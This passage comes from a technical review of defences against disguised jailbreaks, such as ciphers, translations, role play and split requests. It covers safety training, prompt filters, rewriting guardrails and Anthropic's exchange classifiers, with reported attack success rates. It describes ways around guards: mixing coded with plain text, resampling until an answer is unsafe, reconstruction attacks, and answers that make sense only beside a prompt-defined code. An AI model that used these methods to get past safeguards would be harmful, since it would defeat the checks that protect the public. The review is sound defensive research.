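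| | Mistral | 27.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

Training on rewordings helped slightly more than training on reasoning against disguises that resembled the training data, but reasoning helped more against disguises absent from that data. The clearest case is Malayalam, where attacks on Llama succeeded 38% of the time before tuning, 25% after training on rewordings and 11% after training on reasoning. This is consistent with the idea that a model that first restates a request can then judge it in familiar terms.

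The experiment provides little evidence about encoded requests. Yang and colleagues left out standard encodings because their small models could not decode them and produced meaningless text, and the altered spellings they did include stay close to ordinary English. A classifier from Meta scored all the answers, and many of the differences in the table are only a few points.

Of three automated attacks that search for a working prompt, two never succeeded against the tuned models. The third, which adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt, succeeded against Mistral 38% of the time, down from 89% before tuning.

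When the researchers left out the harmless questions, nearly every attack failed, but the model also scored zero on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, apparently because it had learned to refuse everything. With the harmless questions included, Llama's mathematics score stayed within a point of the original. The main experiments do not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a model that habitually looks for bad intent would be most likely to make mistakes on those requests.

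### Safety knowledge that refusal training leaves unused

A model may already know that a disguised request is harmful but fail to act on that knowledge. When Yang and colleagues gave untuned Llama a step-by-step instruction to consider safety first, the success rate of translated requests fell from 22.8% to 3.6%, nearly as low as training brought it. A second instruction asking for the same analysis in a fixed format reduced the rate only to 15.2%, so the wording mattered a great deal.

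*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by sampling several answers from a refusal-trained model and keeping the best one. Safety on unfamiliar jailbreaks improved markedly as the number of answers grew. The paper attributes the failures to shortcut learning in refusal training, and reports that training the model to reason from guidelines generalized better than refusal training did.

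However, safety reasoning does not remove this unreliability. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied what stays unsafe after a version of deliberative alignment. They had seven reasoning models (the teachers) write policy-based reasoning, then fine-tuned six smaller models (the students) on it. Larger teachers were generally safer but did not always produce safer students. Weak teachers also badly damaged students' general performance. When the smallest teacher taught a 14-billion-parameter student, the student's scores on general tasks fell by 48% to 57%.

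The students often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found that, in many of the cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers usually contained safety reasoning, so such reasoning does not guarantee a safe answer. An attacker can exploit the variation between answers by repeating a request until one of them is unsafe.

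Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe answers to the model as it was before the safety training, which they call the base model. On these answers, the tuned model's predictions and internal activity were closer to the base model's than on safe answers. They used this to choose among the eight samples:

$$
y^* = \arg\min_{y_i}\;
\frac{h_{\text{tuned}}(x,y_i)\cdot h_{\text{base}}(x,y_i)}
{\lVert h_{\text{tuned}}(x,y_i)\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{base}}(x,y_i)\rVert}
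$$

$h_{\text{tuned}}$ and $h_{\text{base}}$ are the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt $x$ and the answer $y_i$, taken from the same layer. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the activations point in the same direction. If three answers have similarities of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.71, the method returns the third.

With a fixed layer, choosing answers this way cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three sets of jailbreaks, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The gains remained after a further round of reinforcement learning. However, the selected answers were less useful on ordinary tasks, and scores fell by 7.6% in school mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge. A plausible reason is that a good answer to a harmless question may also resemble what the base model would have written. The method requires generating eight answers to choose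 from, and it leaves most of the unsafe answers in place.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found that GPT-OSS-20B usually resisted disguises used one at a time but could fail when they were combined, even though OpenAI had trained it with deliberative alignment.

A model's written reasoning can be a weakness if users can read it. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, warn that it may contain harmful information even when the final answer is a refusal, and that it shows an attacker how the model decides. They propose training the model to keep the benefit of safety reasoning without writing it out.

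### Harmful instructions and harmful text

A policy can require a model both to recognize harmful instructions and to withhold harmful text. These requirements usually apply together, since a harmful instruction asks for harmful text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* separates them by asking models only to decrypt a message.

If a hidden message is a question about how to make a weapon, decrypting it produces only the question, which doesn't help anyone make the weapon. If the message contains instructions for making the weapon, decrypting it produces those instructions, even though the user asked only for a decryption. A model that checks only requests could refuse the first task, which is fairly harmless, and carry out the second.

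The researchers encrypted 100 harmful instructions, 100 harmful answers and 78 harmless texts, and gave them to five models from 2024. Two of the models could hardly read the codes. The table shows how often the other three recovered a text exactly, averaged over the four easiest codes.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
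| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |

None of the three models behaved as if it only withheld harmful text. Such a model would decrypt harmful instructions about as often as harmless texts, and harmful answers much less often. GPT-4o decrypted harmful answers almost as often as harmless texts. Claude withheld text more often, but it withheld instructions slightly more often than answers, the opposite of what such a model would do.

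Some of the gaps reflect reading errors. In one code, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% on harmless texts to 58% on harmful instructions, but its output for those instructions was still 92% similar to the original on average. A refusal would share little with the original text, so Claude was mostly decrypting these messages with small mistakes. In two other codes, the similarity fell to about 70%, which fits outright refusals better.

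The paper recommends that a model treat any harmful instruction it finds as a reason for caution, then check its answer before giving it. This keeps the model from refusing a harmless decryption or translation. It also gives the model a second chance to catch a disguised request, because a harmful answer in plain language is recognizable however strange the prompt was. A separate classifier can do the same check.

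### Rewarding a safe and helpful answer

In 2025, OpenAI shifted the focus of its own safety training towards the model's answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for GPT-5. It begins with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance, one worded like an engineering calculation and the other like a practical request. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with deliberative alignment, answered the first in full and refused the second. Its reasoning had focused on what the user seemed to intend, and a small change in wording was enough to hide that intent.

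Safe-completion training keeps the written policy, but the model now judges whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing, as under the earlier rules. The model can answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or refuse and suggest something safer. If a user openly states a harmful purpose, it should refuse to give even general information.

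During reinforcement learning, each answer $i$ receives the reward

$$
r_i = h_i \, s_i .
$$

The safety score $s_i$ runs from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score $h_i$ also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by declining with a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

Some made-up scores show how multiplying helpfulness by safety ranks three answers to a request for dangerous technical detail. A complete answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A one-line refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A safe overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so it gets the highest reward, 0.6. If the scores were added instead, the complete answer would get 1 and the refusal 1.1, so dangerous help would be rewarded almost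 as much as a refusal.

Multiplying the two scores still lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.7 would score 0.7, more than the safe overview. The method therefore depends on the judge giving a low safety score to any answer with a significant safety problem.

Yuan and colleagues compared this training with refusal training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, changing only the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though these models differ in many other ways. The test prompts were about 9,000 safety-related messages from ChatGPT users. A model sorted them into benign, malicious and dual-use, where dual-use means that the information has both legitimate and harmful uses.

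In the controlled experiment, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on the other two groups about the same. Safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because the model offered alternatives where the other version only refused. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

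Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Ties account for the rest of the last column.

| Comparison | Safety training | Rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| | Safe completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

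In the controlled experiment, helpfulness improved greatly and safety improved slightly. The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. An attack success rate that counts every violation equally would not reflect this improvement.

The main results include no separate test on coded requests. The dual-use prompts are closer to context-shifting jailbreaks, because their wording doesn't show whether the user means harm. The gain on them in the controlled experiment suggests that judging the answer helps when intent is hidden. But most of these users were probably not trying to get past a safeguard, so the gain is weak evidence of how the model would handle someone who was.

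Safe-completion training could help with encoded requests because, as the decryption experiment suggests, the judge can recognize a dangerous answer in plain English even if the prompt was unreadable. If the attacker also asks for an encoded answer, the judge has to decode it before it can give a useful score. The judge works only during training, on prompts that the developer has collected. After release, the model has to apply the same standard by itself, and if a request uses a code missing from those prompts, the model may still give an answer that the judge would have scored at zero.

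## Decoding or filtering the prompt before the model answers

Safety training relies on the model to recognize a disguised request. A developer can also check the prompt before it reaches the model, and can update that check without retraining the model. The check can block text that looks unnatural, alter the prompt to try to break the attack, or recover the plain meaning and judge that. DARWIN's guard also checks the prompt before the model answers, but it judges the disguised text without altering or decoding it first.

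### Counting characters per token

Detecting coded text with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, takes little compute. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens. Coded words rarely occur in that text, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces.

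In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) turned this into a filter that divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and blocks the prompt if the result is too low. Their example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. A simple letter code leaves the length unchanged but raises the token count to 294, or about 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the original and blocks the coded version.

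They tested the filter with four tokenizers on 19,816 English prompts and five coded versions of each. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.8% for each code, and at least 99.7% for all five together. They do not report false positives separately, but the accuracy figures put an upper limit on their rate. Each comparison used equal numbers of plain and coded prompts, and accuracy for four of the codes was between 99.4% and 99.8%, depending on the tokenizer. For those four codes, even if every error was a false positive, the filter flagged at most about 0.4% to 1.2% of the plain prompts.

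These figures are probably optimistic, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts they tested. The plain prompts were also all in English. Computer code and chemical names tend to split into short tokens, so false alarms might be more common in a programming assistant. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token. The proposed remedy is to add GPT-2's older tokenizer, which breaks up such scripts in a recognizable way. This distinguishes ordinary Chinese from coded English, but it doesn't detect codes applied to Chinese.

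An attacker can also mix coded and plain text. If a 60-character coded request follows the 613-character passage, it adds about 29 tokens at 2.1 characters per token. The whole prompt then averages 673/157 ≈ 4.3 characters per token and passes the filter. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest checking a few tokens at a time. They show that this works on one example but do not measure its false alarms, which could be more common because a single unusual name might set off the filter.

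No threshold on characters per token would catch a disguise written in fluent prose. A story or a question in the past tense uses common words, so it has about as many characters per token as other English text. The same is true of codes that replace words with other ordinary ones. The filter also can't distinguish a harmful coded request from a harmless puzzle, because it measures only the form of the text.

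### Altering copies of the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (2023) began as a defence against attacks that add an optimized string of characters to a request. These strings are so fragile that altering only 10% of the characters, by inserting random ones or overwriting a stretch of the string, cut the attack success rate to below 1%.

One defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and has the model answer them all. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful and returns one of the answers that agrees with the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a wrapper that can be used with any language model.

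If each altered copy still gets a harmful answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that most of $N$ copies do, for odd $N$, is

$$
\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.
$$

With five copies, this is about 6% when $p$ is 0.2 and 94% when $p$ is 0.8. Voting therefore helps only if the random changes usually break the attack. If they usually don't, voting makes the attack more reliable.

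Random changes to a prompt may not disrupt a coded request, because a model that can read the code can often still read it with a few typing errors. Long and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against their eight codes on six open models. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Average change over eight codes | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +10.5 | none | 23 |
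| Qwen2.5 14B | −7.1 | 20 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −5.9 | 32 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −7.5 | 22 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.4 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.6 | 6 | 6 |

The success rate rose in 24 of the 48 combinations of code and model and fell in the other 24. Half of the changes were five points or less, and the average change was a fall of about two points. On the smallest Qwen model, every code worked better with the defence than without it. Long and colleagues do not explain the rises. The altered text may have been even less like the requests that the model had learned to refuse, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

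Changing characters in the prompt also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. For disguised requests, the most useful change of this kind would also remove the disguise.

### Rewriting the prompt in plain English

Broomfield and colleagues, who defined safety across inputs with the same meaning, propose a guardrail that tries to enforce it. It has three steps:

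1. A model rewrites the prompt as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The protected model answers the rewritten prompt.
3. If that answer is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the protected model answers the original prompt.

The guardrail reuses the model's existing safety training for plain English. It can also handle disguises that nobody has listed, provided the rewriting model can decode them. If the rewrite preserves the harmful meaning 90% of the time and the model refuses 95% of the resulting plain requests, the guardrail blocks about 86% of disguised harmful requests.

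Broomfield and colleagues tested the defence on GPT-4o, which both rewrote the prompt and answered it. They compared the defence with NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that uses a language model to check conversations.

| System | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| With the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |

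Both guardrails stopped most attacks, but rewriting led to far fewer refusals of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts used the same disguises as the harmful ones, so the low refusal rate suggests that the rewriting guardrail responded to the underlying request.

However, the test covered only two disguises, both of which spread a request over several images. Broomfield and colleagues chose them because they had worked best against GPT-4o. No equivalent test of the guardrail has covered text codes, translations or stories. Stories may be harder, because the rewriting model has to distinguish fiction the user wants from fiction used as a cover. An attacker who knows about the guardrail could also try to mislead the rewriting model, and the test included no such adaptive attack.

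Rewriting is expensive too. A harmless request needs three runs of a large model instead of one, plus a check for refusal.

### Decoders for known disguises

Ordinary software can undo some disguises with less computation. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a set of decoders in front of LlamaGuard, an eight-billion-parameter guard model from Meta. The decoders cover a standard text encoding, a simple letter cipher and translation into Zulu. The software detects which disguise a prompt uses, turns the prompt into plain English and passes it to the guard.

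They also fine-tuned LlamaGuard with LoRA on examples of ten kinds of jailbreak, including these three. The table shows how many harmful prompts LlamaGuard caught by itself and with both additions.

| Disguise | LlamaGuard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text encoding | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Letter cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Fine-tuning alone produces most of the full system's gain. Across the ten kinds of jailbreak, LlamaGuard alone caught 57.7%. Adding only the decoders raised this to 76.2%, adding only the fine-tuning raised it to 92.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.1%. The decoders therefore added less than two points once LlamaGuard had been trained on the same kinds of attack.

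The decoders are more impressive without the fine-tuning. They raised detection by 18.6 points across ten equally common attacks, although they target only three. If they didn't affect the other seven, they must have raised detection on those three by an average of about 62 points, from 13% to 75%. LlamaGuard catches 82% of the same requests in undisguised English, so decoding seems to bring detection close to that level. It can't correct the mistakes the guard makes even on undisguised text.

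Yang, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on every type of attack they tested, and they acknowledge that performance on unseen disguises is unknown. The training and test prompts were also built from the same harmful requests. The false-positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for LlamaGuard alone. All 2,000 harmless prompts were in plain English, so coded or translated ones might cause more false alarms. For each new code, a developer would need another decoder or more training examples, as in the eight-code experiment.

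### Matching translated prompts to English examples

For translation, it may be possible to skip the decoding. Some embedding models place a sentence and its translation close together, so a guard can compare a prompt in any language with known jailbreaks in English. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a collection of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts for this purpose. They scored each new prompt by its closest match:

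$$
s(x) = \max_{c\in C} f(x)^\top c
$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of prompt $x$ and $C$ is the set of stored embeddings. All embeddings are scaled to length 1, so the product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. The guard blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.66, for example, it blocks a prompt whose closest match scores 0.71 and passes one whose closest match scores 0.58.

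They tested the method on English prompts and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts caught when the threshold keeps false positives at 1% or less.

| Test prompts | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that mostly follow familiar templates | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| New prompts from the same source as the collection | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
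| JailbreakBench, a varied set of harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad mix of unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation lowered detection only moderately, and not at all on the last set. The larger problem is that many unsafe prompts, even in English, do not resemble anything in the collection. All three test languages are widely used, so the results provide little evidence about Zulu or Bashkir, for which an embedding model may have learned much less.

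Adding examples does not solve this problem. On the second set, with a looser threshold, using the whole collection instead of a quarter of it raised detection of unsafe English prompts from 95% to 98%, but also raised false positives from 63% to 80%. Alanova and colleagues also report that the guard removed 96% of successful jailbreaks on this set. That figure is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 20% to 26%, and probably reflects a threshold that would also block many harmless prompts.

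### Comparing guards on the same disguises

A guard's developers usually choose the attacks it is tested on, which makes published results difficult to compare. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compares 33 systems from 17 developers. Its jailbreak tests covered 19 of the systems, of which five were dedicated detectors and 14 were general language models with a short instruction to label each prompt harmful or harmless.

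For one test, the researchers disguised 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests with 13 techniques. Disguised harmless requests still counted as harmless, so a guard could not score well by blocking everything unusual. They also used three other collections of jailbreaks. The table gives average results for six of the guards. The delay and cost averages also include two further collections of prompts.

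| Guard | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Delay (seconds) | US dollars per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| PIGuard | Dedicated | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 | 0.066 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | 1.049 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | 0.105 |
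| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 | 1.249 |

Lakera Guard caught the most attacks but flagged four-fifths of the harmless prompts. General models were much better at distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts, but they took several times as long. Their false-positive rates would still be too high for ordinary traffic, although few ordinary users send prompts like these.

The results for each technique show which guards could interpret the disguise. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts caught, then the percentage of harmless prompts flagged. The third technique uses text characters to draw words, as in ASCII art.

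| Guard | Encodings | Little-used languages | Words drawn in characters | Role play and other framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94 / 0 | 89 / 1 | 12 / 0 | 95 / 19 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94 / 2 | 89 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 95 / 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29 / 1 | 79 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 92 / 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 / 81 | 63 / 0 | 44 / 33 | 67 / 10 |
| PIGuard | 80 / 79 | 17 / 8 | 90 / 88 | 91 / 94 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 69 / 62 |

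GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the harmful encoded requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it must have recovered the meaning of most encoded requests. PIGuard flagged harmful and harmless encoded requests equally often, so it was reacting to the encoding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much the same. Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, let every encoded request through.

When prompts used drawn words, 17 of the 19 guards caught fewer than half of the harmful ones, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues did not test whether a language model would have answered these prompts, and a guard's failure to read a prompt matters only if the model behind it can read it.

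On plain requests, small specialized guards do as well as general models. Qwen3Guard, the classifier that DARWIN started from, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests in a separate BELLS-O test, flagged none of the harmless ones and took 0.19 seconds. Waibl and colleagues did not run it on the disguised requests, where it might do much worse. LlamaGuard caught 82% of plain harmful requests but under 3% of encoded ones.

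### What a guard has to understand

A disguised request gets past a guard and still yields a useful answer when the model can interpret it but the guard cannot. The guard therefore needs to interpret every disguise that the model can, or block prompts it cannot read and accept the false alarms. This is another case of mismatched generalization, here between the guard and the model. Upgrading the model can reopen the gap, because the new model may read codes that the old guard cannot. For this reason, Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the protected one.

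More capable models are not always better guards. GPT-5-nano is smaller than GPT-5-mini but caught over three times as many encoded requests. Waibl and colleagues found that newer or larger models within a family mostly produced fewer false alarms and rarely caught more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, caught about as many as Sonnet 4.5 but flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, down from 25.6%. The general models ran with the least reasoning their settings allowed, to limit cost and delay, so some may have missed requests that they could have decoded with more reasoning.

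When a model serves as its own guard, the guard has the same knowledge as the model but may still do less reasoning. A user may wait several minutes while a reasoning model decodes a difficult prompt, but a guard that delays every request has to decide in about a second. Formal results on filters prove that this difference in computing time lets some prompts through. A developer could let the guard reason for as long as the model does, but would then spend that computing time on every harmless request as well.

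## Classifiers that read the answer beside the question

A filter on the prompt has to interpret a disguised request before the model answers. A developer can also add a classifier that checks the answer and blocks it if it is dangerous. The answer is often in plain language even when the request is not.

Anthropic has built two generations of such a system. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In early experiments, they fine-tuned models on successful attacks, but the training did not carry over reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They turned to separate classifiers instead and concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

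The classifiers were designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed harmful answers to most questions in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with nearly all of them, so a method that works on one question but fails on the next is much less useful to them.

### Training data from a written constitution

The system starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. In the version for chemical weapons, the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden ones include buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed list essential for limiting over-refusal, much as disguised harmless prompts were in WildJailbreak and DARWIN.

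Language models turn the constitution into training data:

1. A model with no safety training writes questions on each topic, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks and combining these changes. The meaning stays the same.
3. An automated attacker reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several turns.

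The researchers also add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. If a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

Sharma and colleagues used this data to fine-tune two language models, an input classifier that judges only the prompt and an output classifier that judges only the answer. An attacker could get past the output classifier by having the model answer in a private code. To prevent this, they trained the input classifier to block any prompt meant to set up coded communication or to make the answer unintelligible to someone who has not seen the prompt.

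### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Chat services display an answer as the model produces it, so the output classifier cannot wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

Each training answer has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the classifier has to produce a score at every token. One option is to compare each token's score with the label separately. This makes training stable, but it ignores the fact that a service cannot undo a decision to stop. The other option is to compare the label with the highest score so far. This matches how the service uses the classifier, but each comparison then adjusts only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues moved gradually from the first option to the second:

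$$
p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau
$$

Here $s_t$ is the classifier's score at token $t$, between 0 and 1, and $p_t$ is the value that training compares with the label. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Suppose the scores for three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When $\omega$ is 0, training uses these scores unchanged. When $\omega$ is 1, it uses 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This reflects the fact that a service with a threshold of 0.6 would stop the answer at the second token, so the low third score would come too late to matter.

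### Over 3,000 hours of red teaming

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype in which both the classifiers and the model they guarded came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran a bug bounty with the security company HackerOne, in which outsiders are paid for finding weaknesses. About 183 people actively took part. Participants were given ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer them.

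An automated judge scored each participant's answers against a list of key details from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. The participants knew how the system was built, and most could revise a report after learning which of their answers had counted.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with participants' self-reported hours. None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten questions, although nine included answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report covered more than five questions. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

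Many of the best reports exploited the judge more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others elicited very long answers that gained points for their length. Sharma and colleagues therefore believe that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

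They also roughly estimated how much partial success helps an attacker. They assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, based on the best participant's six questions out of ten. If a process had ten steps that all needed detailed answers, the chance of getting all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would bring it close to 100%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker could look elsewhere for a missing answer, so the true advantage of blocking universal jailbreaks is probably smaller.

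The prototype would have been unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that blocks so much is much harder to attack successfully. No one found a universal jailbreak in this programme, but in a 2026 summary Anthropic mentions a separate bug bounty in which someone did find one for the first-generation classifiers.

### Disguises missing from the training data

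Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers, lengthened the list of allowed topics and reset the thresholds. Nobody red-teamed this version by hand, but the researchers tested it on automated attacks that combined known jailbreaks, ciphers, translations and rewordings.

The main result comes from 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the data augmentation. Some of the attacks were entirely new, and some were meant to get past classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these attempts by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

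This is much better generalization than in the eight-code experiment. One likely reason is that the output classifier does not need to interpret the prompt. Sharma and colleagues found that output classifiers did better than input classifiers on the held-out attacks.

The amount and variety of training data probably helped too. The classifiers generally caught more attacks as the researchers added data and kinds of transformation, whereas training on more codes had not helped Llama. A narrow subject may also be easier to guard, because a classifier for chemical weapons has to recognize only one kind of content in many disguises, while safety training has to cover every kind of harm.

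The 95% figure may still overstate the system's performance, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak collection while limiting false alarms. The attacks also came from a fixed list and were not adapted to the system.

### Answers that make sense only beside the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported two weaknesses in the paired classifiers. In what the paper calls a reconstruction attack, a user scatters a harmful request through a longer text in harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together, which can get past the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer to get past the output classifier.

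An output classifier can learn to read some disguised answers, such as those in a standard encoding. The harder case is an answer whose meaning depends on the prompt. Suppose a guard must block advice about rye but allow advice about wheat. In one conversation, the user asks the model to call rye "red" and wheat "blue". In another, the user asks for the opposite. The same two answers should then get different treatment:

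| | The answer is "Keep red dry" | The answer is "Keep blue dry" |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt calls rye "red" | Block | Allow |
| The prompt calls rye "blue" | Allow | Block |

Two separate classifiers cannot get all four cases right, however well a developer trains them. To stop the top-left conversation, the system must block either the first prompt or the answer "Keep red dry". Blocking the prompt also stops the harmless conversation beside it, and blocking the answer also stops the harmless one below it. The input classifier could block every prompt that sets up a code, as Sharma and colleagues trained it to do, but it would then stop the two harmless conversations along with the two harmful ones.

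Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens alongside the whole conversation, so it can use a definition in the prompt to interpret an innocent-looking word in the answer.

Reading the answer beside the question should also help classifiers catch split requests. The scattered pieces may look harmless in the prompt, but the model often reassembles them as it begins to answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers their classifiers had already learned to block.

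The exchange classifier was the existing input classifier, shown the answer as well as the prompt. It worked without being trained on prompts and answers together, but the new system needed about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers because it used a larger model to check the answers.

### Screening in two stages

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the main classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm from the smaller classifier uses some extra computation but does not lead to a refusal, so the researchers could make it very sensitive.

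The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. If checking every conversation with the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage system takes roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, about 77% of which goes to the small classifier. The original exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the complete system. Much of the saving came from a newer large classifier and more efficient software, which by themselves cut the compute needed for the checks to a third.

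The system blocks an attack only if both classifiers flag it. If the small one flags 98% of attacks and the large one catches 90% of those, the system blocks about 88%. More importantly, the large classifier checks only the conversations that the small one flags. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection, but it might be unable to decode a new disguise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this risk in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

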